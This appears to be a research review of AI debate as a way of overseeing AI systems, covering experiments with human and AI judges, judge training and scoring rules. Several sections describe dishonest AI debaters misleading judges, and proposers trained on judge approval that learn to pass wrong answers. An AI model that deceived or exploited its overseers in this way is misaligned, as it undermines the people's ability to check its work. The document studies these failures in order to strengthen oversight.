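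Stopping early is the easiest of these errors to avoid. A judge who decides after the opening statements has not seen either side answer the other's case. In a further 8% of the wrongly judged debates in 2023, the judge switched sides and closed the debate immediately, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the switch. The researchers blamed rhetoric for only 8% of the wrong debate verdicts, and superficial features of the debaters' behavior for another 13%.

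In consultancy, the most common failure was that the judge never saw the decisive passage. A dishonest consultant could quote selectively, and a judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the story contained none or the consultant had withheld it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* optimistically concludes from this that honest debaters should make fewer mistakes as they improve, while consultants should get better at hiding evidence. But better debaters also lie better, and it is hard to tell from transcripts how much that would matter. It is much easier for a reader to spot a quotation the honest debater should have used than to think of a better lie the dishonest debater could have told. The judges' high accuracy in these debates may therefore be partly due to dishonest debaters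 arguing badly.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 experiment started with almost no opinion. In 91% of debates, their first estimate was between 45% and 55%, as expected for questions about an obscure story they hadn't read. Two later experiments used judges who already had a belief about the subject.

Carro and colleagues first asked each participant to choose between a true and a false statement about a general topic, for example whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. People who chose the true statement formed the "grounded" group and the others the "erroneous" group. If one group was too large, a script removed members at random. Each participant then answered a more specific question on the same topic, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory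 research. The false general belief made the false specific answer more attractive.

Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and answered the specific question again. The five human experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

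The significance test uses only the people who changed their answer. After debate, 19 people had switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 had switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 had switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more answers than debate did, but almost equally in both directions. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

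Splitting the 92 judges by prior belief gives the following results.

| Prior belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |

Neither change is significant on its own after correction. The erroneous group seems to have gained more, but it also had more wrong answers to fix, and it was still right less than half the time after the debate. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, but this difference was not significant either.

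The overall result is also less secure than its *p*-value suggests. The final score was 53 right answers out of 92, and tossing a coin for each answer would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate and consultancy groups started ten points apart, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Two other groups, 232 people in all, read the same kind of debate and answered again before joining a group discussion. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own. When they are combined with the original 92 judges, accuracy across all 324 rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The combined results are stronger evidence of a real benefit, but they put it at about 10 points instead of 16.

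In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. The 58.4% score was not significantly above chance, so this is only weak evidence that people applied what they had learned to a related question.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge specific claims as true or false, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o served as debater or consultant, with access to reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

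Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate's ten-point lead at the end was statistically significant, although the same 68 people gave all of these verdicts, which makes them weaker evidence than if each had come from a different judge.

Mainstream judges and skeptics both improved by about 7 points with debate. With a single adviser (consultancy), mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and skeptics gained 5. Debate's lead over consultancy reflects both changes, and was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the second lead was not significant.

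Before any debate in this study, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and skeptics 62%, so a skeptical outlook hardly affected accuracy on the specific claims. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 62% and 20%. Their study is therefore a harder test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, but it has a smaller sample.

Judges' confidence made more difference. Among judges in the COVID-19 debates who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

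### How far one AI system can move a person

The consultancy sessions in these experiments also measure how persuasive an AI system is when nobody contradicts it. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge started with the right answer and GPT-4o argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. In another 83 sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and GPT-4o argued for the right one, and 75% of these judges changed their minds. GPT-4o was therefore more persuasive when it argued for the truth, even without an opponent.

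Hearing both sides kept many judges from abandoning a right answer. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard only one side.

The outcome of a debate depends on the difference in persuasiveness between the two sides, so evidence that AI systems can persuade people one-on-one doesn't show how well those people would judge a debate. Greater skill changes the honest debater's chance of winning only if it helps one side more than the other. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of the time, a lead of 241 points on the Elo scale. If both debaters gain 300 points, the honest one still wins 80%. If the liar gains 100 points more than the honest debater, the figure falls to 69%.

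The limited evidence from human judges suggests that greater skill among debaters helps the honest side. Khan and colleagues collected 519 further judgments from people, this time with weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, making the arguments. These models were less able to mislead people as consultants, but people also judged their debates less accurately. In the 2023 experiment, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, although neither change was statistically significant.

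In all of these cases, the debaters could prove that their quotations were genuine, and nobody had trained them on thousands of verdicts from the people judging them. Such training would reward whatever persuades those judges, including arguments that help a liar more than an honest debater.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias and confirmation bias could affect a judge before the arguments begin. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favor information that supports what a person already believes and to discount the rest. The two are hard to separate when the judge already believes that the AI system is probably right.

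Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference to the chatbot in a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered questions with a chatbot's help. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 5.6 messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer and 4.5 in those that ended in a right one. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. If people had been cross-examining the chatbot successfully, longer conversations might have led to better answers.

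This is consistent with people answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 70. A model gets 75 right, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Together they score 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85, better than either alone, although the person has accepted all 15 of the model's mistakes on the unfamiliar questions. The pair does no better than the model alone if the model correctly answers every question the person knows. On long stories that people had no time to read, where prior knowledge was no help, accuracy was not significantly related to the length of the conversation.

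The same researchers then ran an experiment that gave people a good opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

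After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by copying them. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. But they moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so the research had some value.

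Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI system. This justifies more confidence, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose the answer has a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1, and the search would expose a wrong answer with probability *d* but never cast doubt on a right one. Finding no contradiction multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *d*). The chance that the answer is right rises only to 79% if *d* is 0.2, but to 94% if *d* is 0.8.

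GPT-4 got twelve questions wrong. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested for these would have pointed a non-expert toward the right answer, so *d* was probably low. An opposing debater can raise *d* by looking for the contradiction on the judge's behalf. The experiment had no opposing debater, so it does not show that people would make the same mistake in a debate.

Prior belief may be a problem in debates between a proposer and a critic, because the judge always knows which answer the proposer chose. If the judge also knows that the proposer is usually right, the critic has to overcome that belief as well as the proposer's arguments. The experiments on prior belief avoided this by assigning the two answers to identical models.

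### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What the judge could consult | Right without debate | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% | – |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | Quotations chosen by debaters | – | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations chosen by debaters | 60% | 88% | 78% |
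| Rahman and colleagues | Own knowledge | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Own knowledge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The results of the first and third experiments seem to contradict each other because the experiments measure different things. The 60% baseline came from people who had only the question and the two answers, so the 28-point gain includes the effect of the quotations. The 74.8% baseline came from people who already had quotations and the story, so that comparison measures only the effect of the arguments. Quotations had also helped in the single-turn experiment of 2022. In the pilot for the two-turn experiment, some people first judged from the quotations alone, without the story, but the researchers used that pilot to choose judges and set time limits. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate with only the quotations than with quotations and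 arguments together.

The debaters' skill explains another part of the disagreement. Debate showed no advantage in 2023 with GPT-4, which quoted little and repeated itself, but showed a clear advantage with a successor that chose the best of its sixteen drafts. The gains in the last two experiments were probably smaller because the judges already held beliefs about the question and the debaters had no passage, hidden from the judges, that could settle it.

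None of these experiments compared debate with open consultancy, the harder baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The gap between debate and open consultancy could be large. On the questions used by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time without debate. People were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, and would have done far better by copying the model's answers. But copying is safe only if the model is honest, and debate is meant for cases where the judge cannot assume that.

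The questions were also simple in form, with every judge choosing between two short answers. They were hard because judges lacked facts or couldn't see a text. None of these experiments asked people to check a long chain of reasoning that they could read in full but couldn't have produced themselves.

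## Selecting and training human judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked whether researchers could find or train unusually good debate judges. They took the idea from Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs who predicted world events, the "superforecasters", stayed more accurate than their peers and many professionals for years. Irving and Askell hoped debate could have "superjudges" too. They expected debate to amplify a judge's good and bad tendencies. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out could produce unbiased debates, but one who welcomes arguments that support the bias could end up more biased.

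Researchers asked how well people judge without training, whether a filter can pick out good judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and which kinds of training work. Later experiments measured how well people judge, and one tried a filter. None compared trained judges with untrained ones, so the case for training rests mostly on evidence from other tasks.

### Recruiting

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used twelve university debaters, six members of its own research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through a referral-based platform that vetted them for general reasoning, and paid them $35 an hour. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used 400 people from the crowdwork site Prolific, each of whom received $4.50 for about 15 minutes.

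Luck can make judges seem to differ in skill more than they do. In the 2023 experiment, the best two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. But the 19 participants judged only about eight debates each on average, and someone who is right 84% of the time has a one in four chance of a perfect record over eight debates. The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate skill from luck. Under that model, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of debates, and one equally far below average in about 79%.

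The same model gives a much wider range for consultancies with GPT-4, about 52% to 97%, but that estimate rests on only 76 sessions. Khan and colleagues also found that their judges differed less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because some judges did far worse than others when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. An opponent seems to partly make up for a judge's weakness, so choosing the right people may matter less for debate than for supervising a single AI system.

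Recruiters also need judges who do not already know the answers. This gets harder over time, because judges learn about a subject by judging debates about it. Fictional stories avoid the problem if each judge sees only one question per story, but few real subjects can be divided into such unrelated parts.

### Screening without an answer key

Irving and Askell wanted filters for judges that work without an independent source of truth, and Khan and colleagues built one. After a week of training, their 30 recruits judged 24 hard questions without learning the answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. The two rules removed nine people, of whom the agreement rule alone would have removed seven or eight (a quarter of 30).

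When the researchers finally looked at the correct answers, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the consensus is right with probability *c*, a judge is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*) + *a*(2*c* − 1).

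If the consensus is right 95% of the time, a judge with 88% accuracy agrees with it 84% of the time, and a judge with 70% accuracy agrees 68% of the time. More accurate judges agree with the consensus more often as long as it is right more than half the time.

On questions that mislead most people, screening judges by their agreement with the consensus favors the worse judges. If the consensus is right only 20% of the time, a judge who is always right agrees with it 20% of the time, while a judge who is always wrong agrees 80% of the time. Screening would remove people who resisted a systematic error and keep those who share it. A debater trained against that pool would need to find only one weakness. A recruiter can reduce this risk by including some questions with known answers that most people get wrong, and by reading candidates' explanations before rejecting them for disagreeing.

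*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggested comparing judges' verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time to think. Both comparisons cost more than measuring agreement among judges, but they can expose a mistake that most hurried judges make.

### Instructions and practice

In the 2018 proposal, a debater caught in a lie loses. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. It asked judges only to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The judges still came to punish obvious lies heavily, sometimes mistakenly, as when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied.

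Rules can prevent some mistakes better than training can. To keep judges from stopping too early, the researchers suggested requiring at least one more round after the first and after any switch of sides, which an interface can enforce.

Khan and colleagues gave each recruit 24 practice sessions, divided equally among two forms of debate and two of consultancy, and showed the correct answer after each. The practice sessions used easy questions about magazine articles, while the real test used hard questions about science fiction. The researchers made the two sets different because a useful method has to carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without known answers. The New York University team showed judges the answer after every debate throughout the experiment and held group sessions to review the debates that had gone wrong.

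In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman outlines a plan he and Tamera Lanham developed at Anthropic in 2023. Judges would practice in a training domain and learn whether each answer they gave was correct. They could also decline to give a confident verdict when neither side made a compelling case. The plan leaves open whether human judging has blind spots that no training can remove.

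Feedback teaches judges to use any cue that predicts the right answer in the practice debates, even one unrelated to the argument. One tip from the New York University sessions was to ask the AI debater for a summary of the whole story, because GPT-4 might reveal evidence against its own side. A debater trained to win would soon stop revealing such evidence. Irving and Askell describe a similar trick for debates between people about a hidden picture. The judge gives each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. Human liars struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not. Practice debates therefore need dishonest debaters as skilled as those the judge will later face, or the judge will learn to spot only unskilled liars.

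A short practice round is not enough to protect judges from manipulative arguments. The judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* passed a comprehension check and judged a practice debate with immediate feedback. Each then judged one debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of these debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring (exploiting people's reliance on the first information they hear). Among the 369 judges whose answers counted, this moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary debates probably contain weaker manipulation. Every judge did the practice round, so the experiment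 can't show whether it helped.

Researchers disagree about how much more training could improve judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* argued that training judges better could fix many of the errors it found. Bowman, one of its co-authors, later said in his slides that the project had taken many months of intensive effort, so there might be few easy gains left on those questions. Both may be right, since the judges were already within nine points of the estimated ceiling.

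A randomized trial would help settle this and would not be very expensive. It would need about 610 independent verdicts from trained judges and as many from untrained ones to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86%. Khan and colleagues hired judges who spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. At that rate, the trial would need nearly 190 hours of judging, plus the training and some extra verdicts if each person judges several debates.

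### What training has achieved in other tasks

The Good Judgment Project provides some of the best evidence that brief training can improve judgment. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasters who took a course in probabilistic reasoning with a control group over four years of tournaments. The course lasted less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the benefit was still there one to two years after training.

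Some forecasting skills should help a debate judge, such as starting from how often similar claims turn out to be true and revising that estimate in proportion to the evidence. But a debater rewarded for winning will exploit the judge's mistakes by bringing up the judge's weak subject as often as the question allows, whereas a forecaster who is wrong about one kind of election loses points only when such an election comes up.

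Superforecasters kept their advantage from year to year, which suggests real skill, and they tended to have fewer cognitive biases than other forecasters. But they showed this advantage on questions that nobody had chosen to defeat them. A debate judge selected for similar skill would have to keep that advantage while the debaters learned from the judge's verdicts.

Debiasing training is closer to what a judge needs. In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), people either played a computer game or watched a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. The game, which gave personal feedback and practice, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times.

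If a 24% reduction carried over fully to the detective debates, the 8.6-point shift would shrink to about 6.5 points. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the debiasing experiments tested people on the biases they had just studied, and a trained debater can exploit others. Debiasing therefore protects a judge much better against careless persuasion than against a debater that searches persistently for weaknesses. Suppose a judge has six equally exploitable weaknesses, and training removes five. A debater that picks one of the six at random now fails five times out of six, but a debater trained on the judge's verdicts learns to use the remaining one every time.

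People can also learn to judge their own confidence more accurately. Gutierrez de Blume (2021), in *Calibrating Calibration*, pooled trials of methods for teaching students to monitor how well they are doing. The average effect was about 0.56 standard deviations, which puts a typical trained student ahead of roughly 71% of untrained ones. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested whether feedback on people's confidence helps them make decisions with an AI adviser. It randomly assigned 57 people to a feedback session and 60 to none. Everyone then made a prediction, saw the AI system's suggestion and confidence, and decided again. Those given feedback performed better with the AI system and relied on it more sensibly in some respects.

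This should help a judge notice when a debate hasn't settled the question. But calibration depends on the questions and the debaters. A judge who is right nine times out of ten when "90% sure" with today's debaters will become overconfident again if better debaters can make false answers feel just as certain.

### Paying for accuracy

A bonus for each correct verdict, such as the $0.50 paid in the detective experiment, encourages a judge to pick the likelier answer but gives the judge no reason to report confidence honestly. *Are You Really Sure?* paid $1 to anyone whose overall accuracy was above 90%, so people who had already made too many mistakes to qualify had nothing left to gain.

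A proper scoring rule pays the most on average to people who report the probability they really believe. The Brier score can serve as one. Suppose a judge reports probability *q* that an answer is correct and receives

pay = $2 × [1 − (*q* − *o*)²],

where *o* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The table shows what happens to a judge who believes the answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and whose belief is accurate.

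| Reported probability | Pay if the answer is correct | Pay if it is wrong | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 70% | $1.82 | $1.02 | $1.58 |
| 95% | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.46 |

A judge scored by squared error does best by reporting their true belief *p*, whatever it is. If they report *q*, their average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest only when *q* = *p*.

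In practice the rule can confuse people. Khan and colleagues showed their recruits a quadratic score of this kind during training, and many concluded that they should always give the most extreme answer. The reason may be the pattern in the table, where the judge who exaggerates from 70% to 95% earns more than the honest judge in seven cases out of ten and loses heavily in the other three. Someone who looks at results one at a time will mostly see exaggeration rewarded. The researchers removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and had them play a calibration training game for one to two hours. In the main experiment, the judges were slightly underconfident in debates.

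The incentive to work harder is also small. If five more minutes of checking would typically raise the judge's confidence from 70% to 90%, average pay rises from $1.58 to $1.82. That is an extra 24 cents for five minutes, or $2.88 an hour, so a judge paid by the debate would earn more by moving on to the next one. Paying by the hour, with a bonus based on the score, is safer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* paid its judges by the hour regardless of score and ranked them on a leaderboard using the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper. The researchers suspected that judges still stopped too early because the score did not account for the effort of another round. None of these experiments varied the pay, so they do not show which scheme produces better verdicts. Every scoring rule also needs the correct answer, so where most answers are unknown, an employer can score judges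 only on the questions with known answers and must keep them from recognizing which questions those are.

### Separating bias from lack of skill

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and need different training. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures two possible causes separately. It assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of some strength, that true claims make a stronger impression on average, and that the judge accepts any claim above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions from true and false claims, in standard deviations. Bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold. Both come from the judge's true and false positive rates:

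*d*′ = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR)

*c* = −½ [*z*(TPR) + *z*(FPR)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A negative *c* means that the judge accepts claims too readily, at least if true and false claims are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same.

| Judge | *d*′ | *c* | TPR | FPR | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
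| Perceptive and neutral | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Perceptive but trusting | 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Less perceptive, neutral | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |

The trusting judge already distinguishes true from false claims well, and could reach 84% by demanding more evidence before accepting a claim. The same advice would make the less perceptive judge worse, because that judge already demands the right amount of evidence. Practice at checking claims would help the less perceptive judge more.

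Measuring how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, known as *d*′, takes many verdicts, so a researcher could ask judges to rate every important claim in a debate as well as the final answer. Eight debates with six claims each would give 48 ratings, although claims within one debate are not independent. If judges also rate their confidence, meta-*d*′ measures how well that confidence separates their right ratings from their wrong ones. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ shows how well a judge's confidence tracks accuracy, given the judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones. A ratio well below 1 suggests the judge needs calibration training.

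A single threshold is too simple for a judge who is suspicious of plain language and trusting of jargon. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project at an earlier stage of the detective study, proposes to measure such a bias by moving the same advantage from one side to the other and seeing whether the winner changes. The detective study itself fits the equation

logit P(A wins) = *α* + *βX*,

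where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and *X* is 1 if side A has the manipulated arguments, −1 if side B has them, and 0 if neither does. The coefficient *β* measures the pull of the manipulation, whichever side is right. In an otherwise even debate, a shift of 8.6 points means that A would win 58.6% of the time with the manipulated arguments and 41.4% if B had them instead.

These measures describe how a judge responds to a particular set of arguments. Signal detection theory assumes that false claims come from a fixed distribution, but a debater trained to win looks for the false claims that make the strongest impression. The judge's measured *d*′ will then fall, even if the judge is as attentive as before. The measures are useful for deciding how to train a judge, but much less useful for predicting how that judge will do against a new debater.

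### Retesting

A test of a few dozen questions is too short to certify a judge. If a judge is right 88% of the time, their score on 24 questions has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so a second test could easily come out ten points higher or lower. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes about 117 questions, or about 18 hours of judging at nine minutes per question.

The questions also have to be new to the judge. After filtering out unclear questions and stories the judges had already seen, Khan and colleagues had only 200 questions left for all their experiments with people. Irving and Askell had expected this difficulty, because much of the work in forecasting research was collecting enough good questions. Testing whether a whole pool of judges has improved needs fewer questions from each judge, because their results can be combined, but it doesn't show much about whether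 any one judge has improved.

A retest that uses the same kind of debate the judge practiced on will mostly measure familiarity. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends testing judges on questions that exploit cognitive biases, contradict strong beliefs, or involve evidence that is hard to evaluate. Retests should also include debates from the newest debaters and questions from subjects the judge did not practice on. The switch from magazine articles to science fiction met only a small part of the requirement for new subjects, because judges still weighed quotations from a hidden text.

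### Experts or careful lay judges

An expert can recognize a false premise that a lay judge would have to take on trust, but expertise in a subject differs from skill at judging arguments. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, and also that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts. Even experienced courtroom judges are subject to anchoring and hindsight bias. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends that a training program use skilled judges who are not experts in the subject.

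Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with lay judges. In one, even the layperson who was present for the whole debate picked the liar, because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater could have corrected this easily but never learned of it. Irving and Askell solved the problem in the next debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. Such a judge needs a clear explanation of the question more than expertise in the subject.

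That won't always be enough. Bowman planned to move on to GPQA, a set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in other sciences find these questions hard even with tens of minutes and a search engine, so a careful outsider cannot match the debaters' knowledge by looking things up. The outsider can still check a calculation or a quotation, but if the dispute depends on whether an approximation is acceptable in that field, the judge probably has to be an expert.

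Debate training may need many thousands of verdicts, so developers can afford only limited expert time. At nine minutes each, 10,000 lay verdicts take 1,500 hours, and at $35 an hour they cost about $5 apiece. If a specialist charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes, one verdict costs $50, as much as nine or ten lay verdicts. But more lay verdicts won't correct a mistake that all lay judges make. A developer could instead have experts recheck a random 5% of the lay verdicts, which would take about 167 hours. If the two groups often disagree on a certain kind of debate, the developer could send all debates of that kind to the experts.

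## How to judge a single debate carefully

Experts and lay judges alike can avoid some mistakes by working through a debate in a fixed order:

1. Write down an answer and a confidence before reading the debate.
2. Find the claim on which the two sides really differ.
3. Check that claim against the evidence.
4. Discount length, tone and repetition.
5. Correct for who spoke last.
6. State a new confidence.
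7. Abstain if that confidence is too low.

Experiments have tested answering first, speaking order and abstention fairly directly. The evidence for the other steps comes mostly from mistakes judges have made.

Suppose a tenant gives notice on 15 March under a lease that requires "two full calendar months" of notice, and the debate is about when the tenancy ends. The judge has the lease but has not studied it. The proposer answers 15 May and argues confidently, in 150 words, that two months from 15 March is obviously 15 May, that courts have always counted months this way, and that notice takes effect under clause 9 on the day the landlord receives it. The critic answers 31 May and argues in two sentences that clause 14 defines a calendar month as the first to the last day of a named month, so the first two full months after the notice are April and May. The proposer replies that clause 14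 applies only to rent. The critic speaks last and adds that the landlord has already confirmed 31 May by email.

### Answering before reading the debate

Before reading any of this, the judge counts two months forward and writes "15 May, 65% sure". The judge also notes that a definition of "calendar month" in the lease would change the answer.

The strongest evidence for having judges work out their own answer first comes from AI judges. In Zhou's grade-school math experiment with small models, the proposer trained on the judge's approval, and by the end many of its wrong answers looked convincing. Zhou then tried a prompt that instructed the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. With a second prompt, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, and a proposal passed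 only if it matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the proposed answer in both cases.

The proposer got about 90 of this test's 128 problems wrong, so a rate of 1.2% means the judge accepted roughly one wrong answer. But the rate was about the same on 1,319 problems when the judge solved each one without seeing the proposal. A judge from a different model family accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed to its own answer first.

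Zhou made the proposer unusually weak by suppressing its step-by-step reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 20% and supplied plenty of wrong answers to study. The judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so it was far better at the task than the proposer. Debate is supposed to work when the judge is worse than the systems it judges. Zhou's judge also had no critic to listen to.

Commitment may not explain all of the improvement, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with another proposer, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from more than 60% to 1% or less, but the judge that solved the problem first also had its reasoning switched on and could write eight times as much.

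*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a smaller benefit from telling judges to answer the question first. It tested prompts on ten AI judges that had seen plausible explanations for wrong answers. Telling them to answer first raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, while telling them to decide conservatively raised it by 25%. The effects varied by judge. An instruction to answer first may be weaker than Zhou's rule because the judge can still ignore its own answer.

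Few developers use such a rule. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) examined 24 default judge setups from widely used evaluation software and found none that made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the proposed answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### How the judge's own ability limits the method

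Zhou also proved a limit on how many wrong answers a committed judge can accept. Take the problems that the proposer gets wrong, and let *s* be the share of them that the judge solves correctly. The judge works independently of the proposal and accepts it only if the two answers match exactly. Whenever the judge accepts a wrong proposal, its own answer must be that same wrong answer. Therefore

FPR = P(judge's answer = proposer's wrong answer) ≤ P(judge's answer is wrong) = 1 − *s*.

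An independent judge who solves 93% of these problems accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers. Under Zhou's first prompt, the judge accepted 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so Zhou could tell that the prompt had failed to make the judge independent. An independent judge who solves only 30% may accept up to 70%.

How often a judge accepts a wrong answer depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the proposer. If a judge who solves 30% of questions spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, and the proposer gives one of those ten, the judge accepts it 7% of the time. If the question has only two possible answers, every error by the judge matches the proposer's, and the rate rises to 70%.

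The same judge also rejects correct answers that it cannot reach. If it solves 30% of the problems whether or not the proposer is right, its true positive rate (TPR) is 30%. With two possible answers, its false positive rate (FPR) is 70%. TPR − FPR is therefore −0.40, and training on its verdicts would reward wrong answers more than right ones. For the judge who solves 93%, the difference is 0.86. Strict matching therefore works worst on the questions where a judge most needs help from a debate.

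Zhou saw this happen with programming problems. A search picked the program the judge rated highest out of 16, and Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge approved the chosen programs and how often they passed hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own program first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with eight billion parameters. It grew from 59 to 64 points for the smallest judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

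Gozel found the same pattern with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, a program had to merge intervals that touch. A search for programs with high scores produced 96 candidates in each of two runs. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 candidates in one run and 93 in the other scored well but failed hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, both numbers fell to zero. In another task, reading durations such as hours and minutes, the judge's own solution was wrong, and these failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

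Even the judge's success on intervals may have been partly luck. When Gozel asked the same judge to solve that task three times, it succeeded only once. A smaller, cheaper model succeeded all three times and was rarely fooled, even without committing to an answer first. Testing a judge on a few similar problems is a better guide to whether strict matching is safe than the judge's general ability, and it cost Gozel only pennies.

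Judges who rely on their own answers can also be too harsh. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge without the source text flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question seems to have led the judge to form its own belief about the correct answer and judge the given answer against it.

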